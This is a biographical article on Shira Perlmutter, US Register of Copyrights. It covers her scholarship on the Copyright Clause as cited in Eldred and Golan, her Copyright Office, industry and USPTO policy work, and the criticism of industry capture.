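# Shira Perlmutter: copyright scholar, policy official and Register of Copyrights

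## Legal training, teaching and scholarship

Shira Perlmutter is an American copyright lawyer who heads the US Copyright Office as Register of Copyrights. The Librarian of Congress, who appoints the Register by statute, gave her the post in October 2020. She still holds it in December 2026, although President Trump tried to dismiss her in May 2025 and a lawsuit over the attempt is unfinished. Earlier she was a litigator, a law professor, a treaty adviser, a lawyer for media and music companies, and chief policy officer of the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO).

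Copyright gives an author exclusive rights over a work, such as the rights to copy it, adapt it and perform it in public. It covers the author's expression (the actual words, notes or images) but not the facts and ideas, which anyone can use. In the United States it usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, after which the work enters the public domain and nobody needs permission to use it. The main exception during the term is fair use, which allows some copying without permission for purposes such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research. Judges decide fair use case by case on four statutory factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the market for the original.

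Much of Perlmutter's standing as a scholar comes from an argument about the wording of the Constitution's Copyright Clause, which lets Congress grant authors exclusive rights "for limited Times" in order to "promote the Progress of Science". "Science" here has its eighteenth-century meaning of knowledge in general.

The Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, registers copyrights and advises Congress when it writes copyright law. The USPTO, part of the Commerce Department, advises the President on intellectual property, including copyright. The division is not strict, since the Copyright Office also offers its help to the courts and executive agencies (U.S. Copyright Office, 2020). In *Directing IP in DC*, a 2023 profile of the heads of both agencies, Labi put the Copyright Office at 450 people and the USPTO at more than 13,000.

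### From singing to copyright law

Perlmutter came to copyright through music. She took her first degree in linguistics at Harvard, where she sang soprano in two choirs, and then began graduate training in voice at Temple University. There she began to doubt that she would make a career as a classical singer, so she went to law school at the University of Pennsylvania instead. She told Labi that she had never known a lawyer. Looking for an area of law related to music, she took Robert Gorman's copyright class, which led her to choose copyright as her field.

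After graduating in 1983, she worked in New York, first in general commercial litigation at Paul, Weiss, Rifkind, Wharton & Garrison and then at Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman, a small firm that specialised in copyright and trademark. From 1990 to 1995 she was a professor at the Catholic University of America in Washington. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Shira Perlmutter*, her official biography, lists her subjects there as copyright, trademark, unfair competition and international intellectual property.

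Perlmutter expected to stay in universities, but she changed her mind after she began advising the Clinton administration on copyright and computer networks while still on the faculty. Legal practice had trained her to interpret the law and use it for clients. In Washington, she told Labi, she was "looking at the law as something to be shaped and molded". She left the faculty for the Copyright Office in 1995.

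Perlmutter's teaching led to a casebook, *International Intellectual Property Law and Policy*, which she co-authored. American law students use casebooks to learn a subject through edited decisions and legal texts. International intellectual property is awkward to teach this way because there is no world copyright. Each country protects works under its own statute, and treaties require member countries to meet certain minimum standards and to treat foreign authors as well as their own. Her best-known article is about how much freedom those treaties leave a national legislature and how much a legislature gains by joining them.

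### The 2002 article

In 1998 Congress passed the Sonny Bono Copyright Term Extension Act, which added 20 years to copyrights, including existing ones. For new works by individual authors, the term went from life plus 50 years to life plus 70. For works that employees make for companies, and for most works from before 1978, it went from 75 years to 95. As *Eldred Golan and their Aftermath* (2024) notes, the Act kept everything then under copyright from entering the public domain for the next 20 years, though it removed nothing already there.

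Eric Eldred and others challenged the extension of existing copyrights in the Supreme Court. They argued that Congress had no power to grant the extension because a longer term cannot persuade anyone to write a book that already exists, and therefore cannot promote the progress of science.

In *Participation in the International Copyright System*, a symposium article in the Loyola of Los Angeles Law Review, Perlmutter (2002) attacked the middle step. She had been a senior official at the Copyright Office when Congress passed the Act, and was now a vice president and associate general counsel at AOL Time Warner, a media company with many copyrights to extend. The first footnote names her employer and includes a disclaimer that the views are hers alone. Both jobs gave her some interest in the outcome, which is a reason to check her argument closely but not to dismiss it.

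The argument begins with the text of the Constitution, which refers to progress without saying that it can come only from incentives to create. Older American statutes rewarded the person who made a work public. Before the 1976 Copyright Act, writing a work was not enough to obtain federal copyright; the author had to publish it with a copyright notice or register it. Even in 2002, the statute offered 45 extra years of protection to the owner of an old unpublished work who published it in time.

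Perlmutter proposed that if publication counts as progress, active membership of the international copyright system may count too. Books, films and software cross borders, and on the internet nobody can confine them to one country. An American author's earnings and willingness to release work online therefore depend partly on other countries' laws. Stronger protection abroad brings in money that can fund new work. It also makes owners more willing to distribute existing work, and knowledge that spreads abroad can lead to new foreign work that Americans read.

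Membership also brings influence, and she pointed out that the United States had used it to limit rights as well as to extend them. In the 1996 negotiations at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency where countries negotiate copyright treaties, the United States supported a statement that existing exceptions could carry over into the digital world. At the World Trade Organization, it defended the breadth of fair use. She acknowledged that its influence had limits. Other governments had successfully challenged a new American exemption from the performance right, and the United States had failed to get the treaty rules it wanted on several large questions, such as which country's law should apply to a cross-border dispute.

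She then turned to what negotiators need. A treaty is a package in which a country accepts some terms that don't benefit it to get others that do. The 1994 trade agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, created new rental rights for some works but also barred protection for facts and ideas. Sometimes a country makes a copyright concession in exchange for something outside copyright. If a court could strike down any single term that failed to encourage new writing, American negotiators would have to tell their counterparts that they could not expand rights in existing works, protect old foreign works for the first time, or promise that a judge would uphold the agreement. Yet every major copyright treaty requires members to protect existing works, and governments join for that protection because the pressure to join comes from people who already own works.

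The European Union had extended its copyright term to the author's life plus 70 years, but gave the longer term only to works from countries that did the same. By matching it, the United States would get longer protection for its own works there. She argued that the same reasoning should apply to laws that no treaty requires, because countries also influence one another through informal give and take over many years.

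The argument is most vulnerable at that final extension. When a country makes a concession in a treaty, observers can see what it gives up and what it gets in return. They can't do this when Congress passes a law on its own in the hope of goodwill or leverage later, and almost any copyright statute could be defended on those grounds. Perlmutter did accept some limits. Congress could not grant an unlimited term, protect unoriginal material or remove the free-speech safeguards built into copyright law, and it might have to show that a law promotes progress if the Court read the clause's opening words as binding. But these limits would stop only extreme statutes, which was more or less her intention, since she wanted the courts to leave the balance to Congress and the executive.

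### The Supreme Court's use of it

The Supreme Court upheld the extension 7–2 in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* in January 2003. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's opinion relied mostly on history. Since the first copyright statute of 1790, Congress had applied new terms to existing and new works alike. Ginsburg cited Perlmutter's article later in the opinion, when considering whether Congress had acted rationally in passing the extension. She described the European rule, quoted Perlmutter's sentence about matching it, and quoted her warning that the United States would "lose all flexibility" in shaping the international system if incentives to create were the only route to progress. Ginsburg noted in a footnote that Perlmutter worked for AOL Time Warner and had been at the Copyright Office in 1998.

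The citation helped to satisfy a lenient test. The Supreme Court asked only whether Congress could rationally have believed in the benefits, without finding that Perlmutter's predictions were correct. It declined to second-guess Congress "however debatable or arguably unwise" the extension might be.

### Breyer's seven cents

Justices John Paul Stevens and Stephen Breyer each dissented, and Breyer's opinion contains the best reply to the article. Breyer (2003), in *Eldred v. Ashcroft*, asked what the extra years were worth to someone deciding whether to write. Only about 2% of copyrights between 55 and 75 years old still had any commercial value, so he imagined an author with a 1% chance that a book would earn $100 a year for 20 years, starting 75 years from now.

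A 1% chance of $100 is worth $1 a year on average. A dollar that arrives later is worth less than a dollar today, because money can earn interest in the meantime, and Breyer took his assumptions from a group of economists who proposed a rate of 7%. The sum goes in two stages:

- Twenty yearly payments of $1, discounted at 7%, have a combined value of about $10.59 at the point when the stream begins, 75 years from now.
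- A dollar invested at 7% grows to about $160 in 75 years, so $10.59 at that date is worth $10.59 ÷ 160 today, or about 6.6 cents.

Breyer wrote that "less than seven cents" would not move any potential Hemingway. Using the same arithmetic, he argued that a 95-year copyright is already worth more than 99.8% of a perpetual one, which is difficult to reconcile with the words "limited Times".

Akerlof, Arrow and colleagues (2002) thought it highly unlikely that the benefits of the extension outweighed its costs. Their brief, *The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998*, had seventeen signatories, all economists and five of them Nobel laureates. Liebowitz and Margolis disputed parts of it in *Seventeen Famous Economists Weigh in on Copyright*. The majority responded to the percentages by pointing out that, on the same assumptions, the 1976 term was worth 99.4% of a perpetual copyright and even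 the 1831 term was worth 94.1%, so the same method would make statutes invalid that nobody thought unconstitutional.

The seven-cent estimate looks decisive against the claim that longer terms produce more books, but it does not affect Perlmutter's central argument that a copyright law can promote progress without inducing anyone to write. Some of her supporting points are more vulnerable to it. She counted higher foreign earnings as a benefit because they strengthen the incentive to create, and she thought strong American protection would encourage people to create and release their work in the United States. Insofar as those gains depend on royalties from the last 20 years of a copyright, they too are worth only pennies.

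Besides incentives, Breyer directly addressed the international argument, and mentioned "the law review author" when he did. He pointed out that the Act did not align American and European terms for the most commercially important works. An American film made for a studio would now be protected for 95 years, while comparable European rights lasted 50 years, 70 years or life plus 70, depending on the case. The terms matched only for works created since 1978 by named individuals, and the effect on those works would come generations later. He also did not regard earning more from exports as a purpose of copyright.

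He also weighed the extension's burdens on the public, which Perlmutter's article does not weigh. Books, songs and films of the relevant age still earned about $400 million a year in royalties, so the extension would move several billion dollars from the public to existing owners. Archives and teachers would have to trace the owners of works with no commercial value, and one digital archive had spent about a dozen hours per work clearing rights.

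Breyer's most telling remark is a concession he made in answer to the majority, which had warned that his reasoning would also invalidate the 1976 Act, which lengthened the term to life plus 50 years. He said the 1976 Act was different because it had enabled the United States to join the Berne Convention, the leading multilateral copyright treaty, which requires that term. So he too treated participation in the international system as a copyright benefit that could justify a longer term, but he and Perlmutter disagreed about whether the 1998 Act had produced any such benefit. He seems to have been right on that narrower question, because no treaty required the extension and her most persuasive examples were all of treaties. Her strongest surviving point is the European rule, under which American works did stand to gain years of protection, but the owners of old copyrights would be the first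 to benefit.

### *Golan v. Holder*

In 1994 Congress granted copyright to foreign works that were still protected at home but free for anyone to use in the United States, often because the author had missed an American formality such as renewal. In 2002 Perlmutter cited this restoration as a law that could not possibly encourage new writing but that treaty membership required. Conductors, musicians and publishers who had been using such works for free challenged the law and lost, six votes to two, in the Supreme Court case *Golan v. Holder* (2012).

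Here the international benefit was concrete. The Berne Convention required its members to protect one another's existing works. The United States had avoided doing so since it joined in 1989, but after 1994 the World Trade Organization could authorise trade penalties against countries that failed to comply. Ginsburg, again writing for the Court, cited the article four times in three pages. She used its history of publication requirements to show that spreading existing works is a proper aim of copyright, and she repeated the line about losing all flexibility. She also gave more weight to the earlier quotation, which had helped to show in 2003 that Congress was being rational, by citing it as a rejection of the idea that only new works count. The Court held that incentives to create are "not the sole means" by which Congress may promote the progress of science. Breyer dissented again, this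 time with Justice Samuel Alito.

The *Golan* opinion also twice cites testimony that "Professor Perlmutter", then at Catholic University, gave to a joint congressional hearing on the restoration law in 1994. One citation concerns the refusal of Thailand and Russia to protect older American works until the United States did the same for theirs. The other supports the proposition that a well-functioning international system encourages the spread of existing and future works.

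## Treaties, statutes and industry work, 1994 to 2012

Advisory work drew Perlmutter into policy in 1994–95, when, according to Penn Law's *Shira Perlmutter L ’83*, she was copyright consultant to the Clinton administration's Advisory Council on the National Information Infrastructure. The National Information Infrastructure was the administration's name for the computer networks it expected to connect homes, schools and businesses. The council's members came from outside the federal government and advised the Commerce Department on how the networks should develop, including how to handle copyright.

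A separate group of federal officials, the Information Infrastructure Task Force, produced the better-known document of the period, a 1995 White Paper on intellectual property. Its proposals included a ban on devices that defeat copy protection. Perlmutter's biographies connect her only with the council and don't credit her with any particular recommendation. Bills based on the White Paper stalled in Congress in 1996, so the administration took similar proposals to the treaty negotiations in Geneva. By then Perlmutter was a government official.

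### A new post at the Copyright Office

In 1995 the Copyright Office set up an Office of Policy and International Affairs, headed by a new Associate Register. Perlmutter was the first to hold the post. Combining policy and international affairs made sense because a rule about copying on a network is of little use if it applies in only one country, and a negotiator has to know what Congress is likely to enact. According to the American Intellectual Property Law Association (AIPLA) notice *Shira Perlmutter Is Named Register of Copyrights* (2020), she advised Congress and the administration, prepared congressional testimony and answered lawmakers' questions. Labi adds that Perlmutter was deeply involved in the decade's treaty negotiations.

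AIPLA lists her in the post from 1995 through 1999, and Labi says she left for WIPO after five years. The two accounts agree if Labi was counting calendar years.

### From Geneva to the DMCA

In December 1996 governments meeting at WIPO adopted two treaties, one for authors and one for performers and record producers. Both required members to give rights holders control over making their works available on demand, for example by putting a song on a website. Both also required "adequate legal protection" against people who break rights holders' technical locks or strip out the electronic information identifying a work and its owner. The draft had specifically banned lock-breaking devices, but delegates replaced the ban with the vaguer word "adequate", which left each country to decide how strict to be.

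A copyright treaty needs the Senate's consent by a two-thirds vote, and Congress has to pass a statute wherever existing American law falls short of the treaty. The Senate approved both treaties in October 1998, and President Clinton signed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) a week later. The United States ratified the treaties in September 1999, and they came into force in 2002, after thirty countries had joined each.

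Congress took the strict option on digital locks in the DMCA, which makes it illegal to break a lock that controls access to a work, such as the encryption on a DVD. Most courts have read this ban to apply even when the person then makes fair use of the work. The Act also bans trade in tools for breaking locks that control either access or copying. Because these bans could obstruct lawful uses, Congress added some permanent exceptions and a review every three years. In that review, the Librarian of Congress can suspend the ban on breaking access locks for particular kinds of work, on the Register's recommendation.

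The DMCA's other main part limits the liability of online services. A company that merely carries its users' traffic does not owe damages for their infringements. One that stores users' files has similar protection if, among other conditions, it removes infringing material when the copyright owner notifies it. The treaties didn't require these limits. They came with an agreed statement that supplying the physical facilities for a communication is not itself a use of the work, but they included nothing like a takedown system. The limits were a domestic bargain with telephone companies and online services, including America Online, which feared that stronger copyright would make them liable for their customers' infringements.

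Perlmutter's own contribution to this work is hard to isolate. AIPLA lists the DMCA among the matters on which she advised, and David Kappos, who later hired her at the USPTO, told Labi that she had negotiated the treaties. But the head of the Patent and Trademark Office led the American delegation in 1996, and neither account connects her to a particular clause. Her role in the study that Congress ordered when it passed the DMCA is better documented.

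### The distance education report

American law has long let teachers perform and display works in class without permission. A companion exemption, section 110(2) of the Copyright Act, covered distance teaching as it existed in 1976, mostly broadcasts to classrooms. Bills to extend it to computer networks appeared in 1997, and in April 1998 three senators asked the Copyright Office to hold discussions among the interested parties. The subject proved too complicated to settle in time for the DMCA, so section 403 of that Act gave the Register six months to recommend how to promote digital distance education while keeping "an appropriate balance" between owners and users. Congress wanted to know whether the law needed a new exemption and, if so, which works it should cover, how much of each, who should benefit, and whether schools should have to use technical protection.

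The U.S. Copyright Office named Perlmutter as a contact in its public notice on the study. Her staff held hearings in three cities, arranged demonstrations of online courses and, for the first time at the Office, took comments and replies electronically. A consultant wrote a separate study of licensing, and three outside specialists advised on technology. Register Marybeth Peters wrote in her acknowledgements to the Office's *Report on Copyright and Digital Distance Education* (1999) that Perlmutter guided the project throughout, wrote much of the text and edited all of it. Peters also credited two of Perlmutter's staff, Sayuri Rajapakse and Rachel Goslins, with substantial portions. AIPLA's description of Perlmutter as "lead author" is therefore fair.

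Educators and copyright owners disagreed about whether there was a problem. Educators told the Office that they often could not find the owner of a work, waited too long for an answer or faced unreasonable prices, and that journal articles and films were the worst cases. Copyright owners replied that online teaching was flourishing under existing law and that schools should budget for licences as they did for computers. They also feared that a student with a digital copy could send it to acquaintances worldwide. Nearly everyone agreed that fair use applied online, but they disagreed about which uses would qualify.

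Perlmutter's team dealt with this by separating two kinds of change. Some limits in section 110(2) unintentionally reflected the technology of the time. For instance, a broadcast needs no stored copy, but a computer network makes temporary copies along the route, so an exemption that covered only performance and display was useless online. Removing such limits would continue the policy of 1976. Other limits were deliberate choices about whose market to protect, and the Office wanted more caution in changing these because licensing systems and protective technology were changing quickly.

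The Office recommended easing the technological limits by allowing the copies that a transmission requires, letting teachers keep material on a server for the duration of a course, and dropping the requirement that students sit in a classroom. Only enrolled students could have access, and the material had to be part of the equivalent of a class session. Schools would have to adopt copyright policies and apply technology that "reasonably" prevented unauthorised access and onward copying. The condition on onward copying relied on tools that the Office acknowledged were only just reaching the market and might not be widely adopted.

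The hardest policy choice was how to treat film. The old exemption let distance teachers perform only nondramatic literary and musical works, such as a poem or a song, because Congress had thought films and plays could be harmed more. The Office proposed a compromise that would add the excluded categories but allow only "reasonable and limited portions" of them. It suggested keeping works made primarily for teaching out of the exemption, since schools are their main customers.

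The Office declined to go further, although libraries had asked for an exemption for electronic reserves, the supplementary readings that students consult outside class, and some educators wanted the same freedom online as in the classroom. It also advised against intervening in licensing prices, but said that Congress should look at "orphan works", whose owners cannot be found.

Peters (1999), in *Statement of Marybeth Peters*, presented the findings to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 May. Congress enacted most of them, with some changes, in November 2002 as the Technology, Education and Copyright Harmonization Act, or TEACH Act. It added an accreditation requirement for educational institutions, although the Office had not been convinced that the law should include one. Congress also narrowed the exclusion for teaching materials to works produced or marketed primarily for online instruction.

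### A film clip, before and after

A lecturer at an accredited nonprofit university might want her students to watch four minutes of a Hollywood film on the course website. In a classroom, she could show them the whole film from a lawful copy without asking for permission.

Before the TEACH Act, section 110(2) would not have helped a teacher who wanted to show students a film clip online. The exemption did not cover showing films or the copy made by uploading the clip. It also might not have covered students who preferred to study at home. The teacher could ask the studio for a licence or rely on fair use. She had a good argument that using a short clip for criticism was fair, but the Copyright Office noted in 1999 that no court had yet ruled on fair use in digital distance education.

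After the Act, four minutes of the film would probably count as a reasonable and limited portion, but the lecturer could not post the whole film. The university could keep the clip on its server if she used it as an integral part of a class session, the clip was directly related to the teaching, and the site admitted only enrolled students. The university also had to have a copyright policy, tell students that the material might be under copyright, and use technology that reasonably prevented them from keeping the clip after the session or passing it on.

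An instructor whose copy was an encrypted DVD would have to break the encryption to extract a clip, which the DMCA still prohibited, and the TEACH Act created no exception. The Act did let the university digitise the portion from an analog copy, such as a videotape, when the digital version was locked. In 2006 the Librarian of Congress allowed film and media professors to break DVD encryption to compile clips, but only for classroom use.

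### WIPO and AOL Time Warner

Perlmutter had left government before the TEACH Act passed. She went first to Geneva as a WIPO consultant on copyright and electronic commerce, when few countries had yet put the treaties into law. Her official biographies list no report or proposal from the consultancy. Labi treats it mainly as diplomatic experience.

Perlmutter next worked for Time Warner, which some accounts call AOL Time Warner. The company used that name from its merger with America Online in January 2001 until late 2003. She was there by 2002, when she published her article on the international copyright system. She probably stayed until about 2006, since AIPLA says she spent six years in her next job, which she left in early 2012.

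The company owned a film studio, record labels, magazines, CNN and the largest American internet service. Its studio wanted to prevent copying, its journalists needed to quote other people's work, and its internet business did not want to be liable for what its subscribers did. "Virtually every perspective was represented within the company", Perlmutter told Labi, and her job was to produce one policy that accommodated them all.

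AOL Time Warner filed comments in the 2003 review of the DMCA's ban on breaking access locks, opposing a series of proposed exemptions. Most of these would have let people play discs on equipment of their choice or get around region coding, which stops a disc sold in one part of the world from playing in another. The company said it valued fair use because its own entertainment and news businesses depended on it, but argued that fair use had never guaranteed anyone a copy in the most convenient format.

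The filing's main argument was economic. Before digital media, copies wore out and were slow to duplicate, so sellers could tolerate some copying. A digital copy is perfect and costs almost nothing to send. Locks let a company sell limited access at a low price, and the filing gave the example of paying about $4 to watch a film on demand instead of $20 to own the DVD. Without enforceable locks, the company said, copyright owners would have to charge everyone the full price of a permanent copy.

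The U.S. Copyright Office's *Rulemaking Hearing* (2003) records that Perlmutter appeared for the company on 2 May 2003. Peters, her former boss, chaired the hearing. Phil Gengler, who used only the Linux operating system, told the panel that he had no licensed way to play DVDs on his computers. Robert Moore, whose company 321 Studios sold DVD-copying software, said that discs scratched and warped and that owners needed backups.

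AOL Time Warner had compared such requests in its filing to buying an eight-track tape in the 1970s and expecting free upgrades forever. That is a reasonable answer to someone who wants a second copy in a new format, but Gengler wanted to play an ordinary disc on a computer that was technically capable of playing it. The pricing argument doesn't fit his complaint well either, because he was not asking to pay a rental price for permanent use. The Librarian nevertheless granted no exemption for DVDs that October.

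The filing shows how a single policy could work in practice. The newsroom's interest appears as a commitment to fair use in principle, but the company sided with the studio on the actual dispute. This is only one filing, though, and it concerned locks on films, where the studio had the most at stake.

### The record companies' lawyer

Perlmutter's next job was in London at the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry (IFPI), where she was the executive vice president in charge of legal policy worldwide. Because IFPI represents record companies, she had no opposing businesses to reconcile. The American Intellectual Property Law Association says she developed and coordinated positions on copyright, trade and other legal issues.

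The best contemporary description of the work comes from reports on IFPI's appointment of David Carson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, as its head of global legal policy in September 2012. New (2012), in *Revolving Door*, quoted IFPI as saying that he would coordinate the industry's legal strategy worldwide and work with governments on issues including "robust legislation to help tackle online piracy". Techdirt's *Revolving Door*, a post on a technology blog often critical of copyright law, said that Carson was in effect replacing Perlmutter. If so, her job was to advocate for the record industry, and the positions she coordinated there are weak evidence of her own views.

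### The charge of capture

New presented the two moves as part of one pattern. Carson went from government to the music industry months after Perlmutter had gone from the music industry to the USPTO. The worry is that officials bring their old employers' assumptions with them and that they may go easy on companies that could hire them later.

Public Knowledge, a Washington advocacy group that favours broader user rights, made this case against the Copyright Office most fully in a 50-page report in September 2016, *Captured: Systemic Bias at the U.S. Copyright Office*. In its summary, the group said that people moved back and forth between the Office and the content industry, and that the Office typically sided with large rights holders over consumers, technology companies and libraries. Intellectual Property Watch's *US Copyright Office Charged With Industry Bias* (2016) reported that recent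 press releases supported the claim about hiring, since nearly every recent leader and senior lawyer had come from the industry side.

Techdirt's *The Copyright Office Acts As Hollywood's Lobbying Arm* quotes two of the report's examples. In one, the Office changed a footnote in a memorandum for a lawsuit that record labels had brought against the internet radio company Launch Media. Launch's lawyer said the drafter had told him the change followed a call from the record industry's trade association. In the other, a federal appeals court hearing a case against the video site Vimeo rejected the Office's view that the DMCA's liability limits did not cover sound recordings made before 1972. The Launch story, if accurate, is evidence of improper influence, but the Vimeo ruling shows only that the court disagreed with an Office position that favoured record companies.

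Neither Public Knowledge's summary nor Techdirt's account mentions Perlmutter. She was at the USPTO in 2016 and became Register four years later, so the report cannot be an assessment of her leadership. Later critics applied the argument to her. Above the Law's *Top Disney Lawyer To Become Top Copyright Office Lawyer* (2022) cited her jobs at IFPI and Time Warner as a reason to doubt that the Office could protect the public interest.

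*Kapture* (2016), an abusive reply to Public Knowledge on the musicians' rights blog The Trichordist, makes one useful point. It says the group's report counted seven people who had left the Office for the copyright industries in 22 years but omitted William Patry, who had worked at the Office and later became Google's senior copyright counsel. In another reply, Truth on the Market's *Public Knowledge’s Lonely Echo Chamber of Copyright Advocacy* (2016), Geoffrey Manne and Neil Turkewitz suggested that experienced copyright lawyers simply have varied careers. Turkewitz had been a senior executive at the American record industry's trade association.

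The natural reply, that Perlmutter's duties were broader than her employers' names suggest, has some force for Time Warner, which owned America Online. AIPLA notes that she handled policy there for journalism and online services as well as creative content, although the 2003 filing shows which side prevailed in at least one dispute. The reply has no force for IFPI, where she spent longer than she had in her first post at the Copyright Office.

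The distance education report is better evidence in her favour. Copyright owners had asked the Office to leave section 110(2) unchanged, but she and her colleagues recommended expanding it to cover, among other things, portions of the films that owners most wanted to protect. This suggests she was not hoping to please a future employer. Because she wrote the report before she had worked for a media company or a trade body, it can't show whether a decade in industry changed her views.

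## Policy chief at the USPTO and appointment as Register

Perlmutter left the record industry in early 2012, when David Kappos, then head of the USPTO, hired her as Chief Policy Officer and Director for International Affairs. She held the job until 2020, under Presidents Obama and Trump. Her work there is the best available evidence of whether a decade in industry had changed her views.

Perlmutter advised the agency's director, who is also the Under Secretary of Commerce for Intellectual Property. According to the host who introduced her 2013 lecture *From Paralysis to Progress*, she oversaw domestic and international policy, relations with Congress, a training academy, the chief economist's work, and the attachés who represent the agency abroad. This work covered patents and trademarks as well as copyright.

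She also managed the agency's work with the Office of the US Trade Representative, which negotiates trade agreements, according to IPWatchdog's *Shira Perlmutter to Head U.S. Copyright Office* (2020). Since the early 2000s the United States had been writing detailed rules modelled on the DMCA into those agreements. If Congress later relaxes such a rule at home, the country may be in breach of the agreement. A questioner raised this problem when Perlmutter spoke to intellectual property scholars in August 2014. According to the law professor Rebecca Tushnet's notes, published as *IPSC part 8* (2014), Perlmutter replied that negotiators need some certainty about what American law is, but that agreements should not become straitjackets. She said she would personally have preferred the earlier agreements to contain less detail and more general principle.

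Her 2002 article had stressed the influence a country gains by joining international agreements, and here she acknowledged a drawback. Her preference did not prevail, at least on online services. The agreement with Mexico and Canada that took effect in July 2020 again contained detailed rules on notice and takedown.

### The Beijing and Marrakesh treaties

AIPLA credits Perlmutter with co-leading the American delegations that negotiated two WIPO treaties in her first eighteen months.

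Governments adopted the Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances in June 2012. It gives actors and other performers control over the copying, distribution and online release of their recorded audiovisual performances. The 1996 treaty for performers had given singers rights in their records but had not covered actors' performances in films. An attempt to agree on an audiovisual treaty failed in 2000 because governments could not settle how a performer's rights should pass to the producer, who needs them to sell the film. The final text lets each country transfer the rights to the producer once the performer consents to the recording, unless their contract provides otherwise. Negotiators reached that compromise, the hardest of the negotiations, in 2011, before Perlmutter joined the USPTO.

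The Marrakesh treaty of June 2013 limits copyright by requiring members to let people make braille, audio and other accessible copies of published works, without the copyright owner's permission, for readers who are blind or cannot use ordinary print. Members must also let organisations serving these readers send the copies across borders, so that a library in one country need not record an audiobook that a library elsewhere has already made. American law had allowed accessible copies since 1996, and the main change the treaty required was to cover imports and exports.

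President Obama sent both treaties to the Senate in February 2016. The Senate approved Marrakesh in June 2018, and Congress amended the Copyright Act that October. The United States ratified the treaty in February 2019, and it took effect there three months later. The Beijing treaty came into force in April 2020 without the United States, which has signed but not ratified it.

### The Green Paper

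Her largest copyright project began before she arrived. In April 2010 the Commerce Department set up an Internet Policy Task Force. The USPTO and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the department's adviser on telecommunications and the internet, led its copyright work. They held more than a dozen listening sessions and received hundreds of comments. A dispute then broke out over the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), a bill that would have let the government and copyright owners cut off foreign piracy sites from American users, advertisers and payment companies. Wikipedia and thousands of other sites protested in January 2012, some by shutting down for a day, and Congress dropped the bill. Perlmutter said in her 2014 talk that the dispute had interrupted the Task Force's work.

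The Task Force published the green paper *Copyright Policy, Creativity, and Innovation in the Digital Economy* on 31 July 2013. A green paper sets out issues and invites views before a government reaches conclusions. *Quick look at the Green Paper on Copyright Policy, Creativity, and Innovation* (2013), by the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, lists Perlmutter first among the paper's four principal drafters.

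The Department of Commerce (2013) announced that the administration already supported a performance right for recordings played on the radio, since American stations pay songwriters but not performers or record companies. The administration also wanted prosecutors to be able to seek felony penalties for illegal streaming, as they already could for illegal copying. The Task Force supported efforts to reform music licensing and let people unlock their mobile phones, as well as the Copyright Office's work on orphan works, libraries and small claims.

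It left five questions open for further consultation:

- whether the law on remixes needed to change;
- whether people should be able to resell digital copies;
- how large statutory damages should be;
- how to improve the DMCA's notice-and-takedown system;
- whether the government should help to build better online licensing.

KEI complained that the paper spent 38 pages on enforcement and 28 on the balance between rights and exceptions, with little from users' point of view. It also objected to the Task Force's support for "graduated response", in which internet providers send escalating warnings to customers accused of sharing files. The complaint about emphasis has some basis, since both legal changes that the Task Force endorsed outright would have helped copyright owners, particularly record companies. But the administration had already supported both changes, so they are little evidence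 of any views Perlmutter brought from IFPI.

### Paralysis and pragmatism

Perlmutter gave *From Paralysis to Progress: The (Useful) Art of Copyright Pragmatism* as the Copyright Society's Brace Lecture in New York on 4 November 2013, and lectured under the same title at Catholic University the following spring. According to the abstract of the Catholic University lecture, she started from the premise that Americans want copyright law to make sense, be fair and reflect the technology they use, and that Congress and regulators have struggled to provide such a law. She developed both halves of the title in an August 2014 talk.

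She said American copyright policy had stalled for about ten years after a burst of legislation in the 1990s. Copyright had once concerned a fairly small group of industries, but now every consumer was a user, a creator and a publisher, and newspapers followed the subject. Industries with no previous presence in Washington had hired lobbyists, and ordinary people could flood Congress with messages. Distribution chains were longer, and copyright overlapped with telecommunications, privacy and cybersecurity. More people could therefore block a proposal, as the defeat of SOPA had shown.

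The Green Paper met some of this resistance. Troy Dow, a Disney lawyer, told a conference in April 2014 that the paper's streaming proposal had prompted a "Stop SOPA 2013" petition almost as soon as it was published. Enough people signed to require a White House response, according to the notes in Tushnet (2014), *Next Great Copyright Act Conference, reform*. A second petition followed the first meeting on takedown, although the participants had only agreed to talk.

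Perlmutter saw some appeal in rewriting the whole Copyright Act but thought it would be politically difficult and have serious international consequences. She favoured narrow bills, combined into packages so that each side could trade one point for another. She also wanted people to stop assuming that legislation was the best answer, because a bill that took ten years to get through Congress would not solve the problem. In her view, agencies could make rules, companies could agree on good practice, and engineers could fix some problems themselves. Whatever the method, the public had to regard the result as legitimate.

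In the debate over takedown notices, for example, copyright owners complained that users reposted material as soon as a service removed it, services complained about the volume of notices, and both feared what Congress might do if it reopened the DMCA. A pragmatic approach meant that owners would settle for better procedures instead of tougher law, while services would do more than the law required, with the possibility of legislation as their incentive.

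### From consultation to White Paper

The Task Force asked for comments on its five questions in September 2013 and held a public meeting on 12 December. It assigned takedown to a forum of copyright owners, online services and public interest groups, which first met in March 2014, and held a separate public meeting on licensing in April 2015. Officials held roundtables on remixes, resale and damages in Nashville, Cambridge (Massachusetts), Los Angeles and Berkeley. In August 2014 Perlmutter expected to publish conclusions within six to nine months, but it took seventeen.

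Perlmutter and John Morris of the NTIA presented the *White Paper on Remixes, First Sale, and Statutory Damages* on 28 January 2016. She led the USPTO's team, according to Standeford's *Internet Policy Task Force Seeks Changes To US Copyright Statutory Damages Law* (2016). The team now included David Carson, the former Copyright Office lawyer who had gone to IFPI in 2012.

A remix combines existing material into something new, such as a video set to someone else's song. Its maker needs a licence unless the use is fair. Perlmutter had told a Kernochan Center (2013) symposium that fair use was a doctrine "of great beauty and of great weakness", flexible but unpredictable. The Task Force recommended no change to the statute, which kept that flexibility. It also rejected a compulsory licence, which would have required copyright owners to permit remixes for a set fee. It suggested that owners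 and remixers negotiate guidelines on what counts as fair, to reduce the uncertainty.

At the April 2014 conference, the law professor Jennifer Rothman had already warned that negotiated remix guidelines could come to be treated as a maximum if remixers were poorly represented, as had happened with guidelines for classroom copying. Publishers and authors drew up the classroom guidelines in the 1970s with little input from universities and none from students. They meant them as a minimum that teachers could safely copy, but courts later treated them as a limit. According to Standeford, Perlmutter told a press briefing that the Task Force had received input from organisations that represent people who remix at home.

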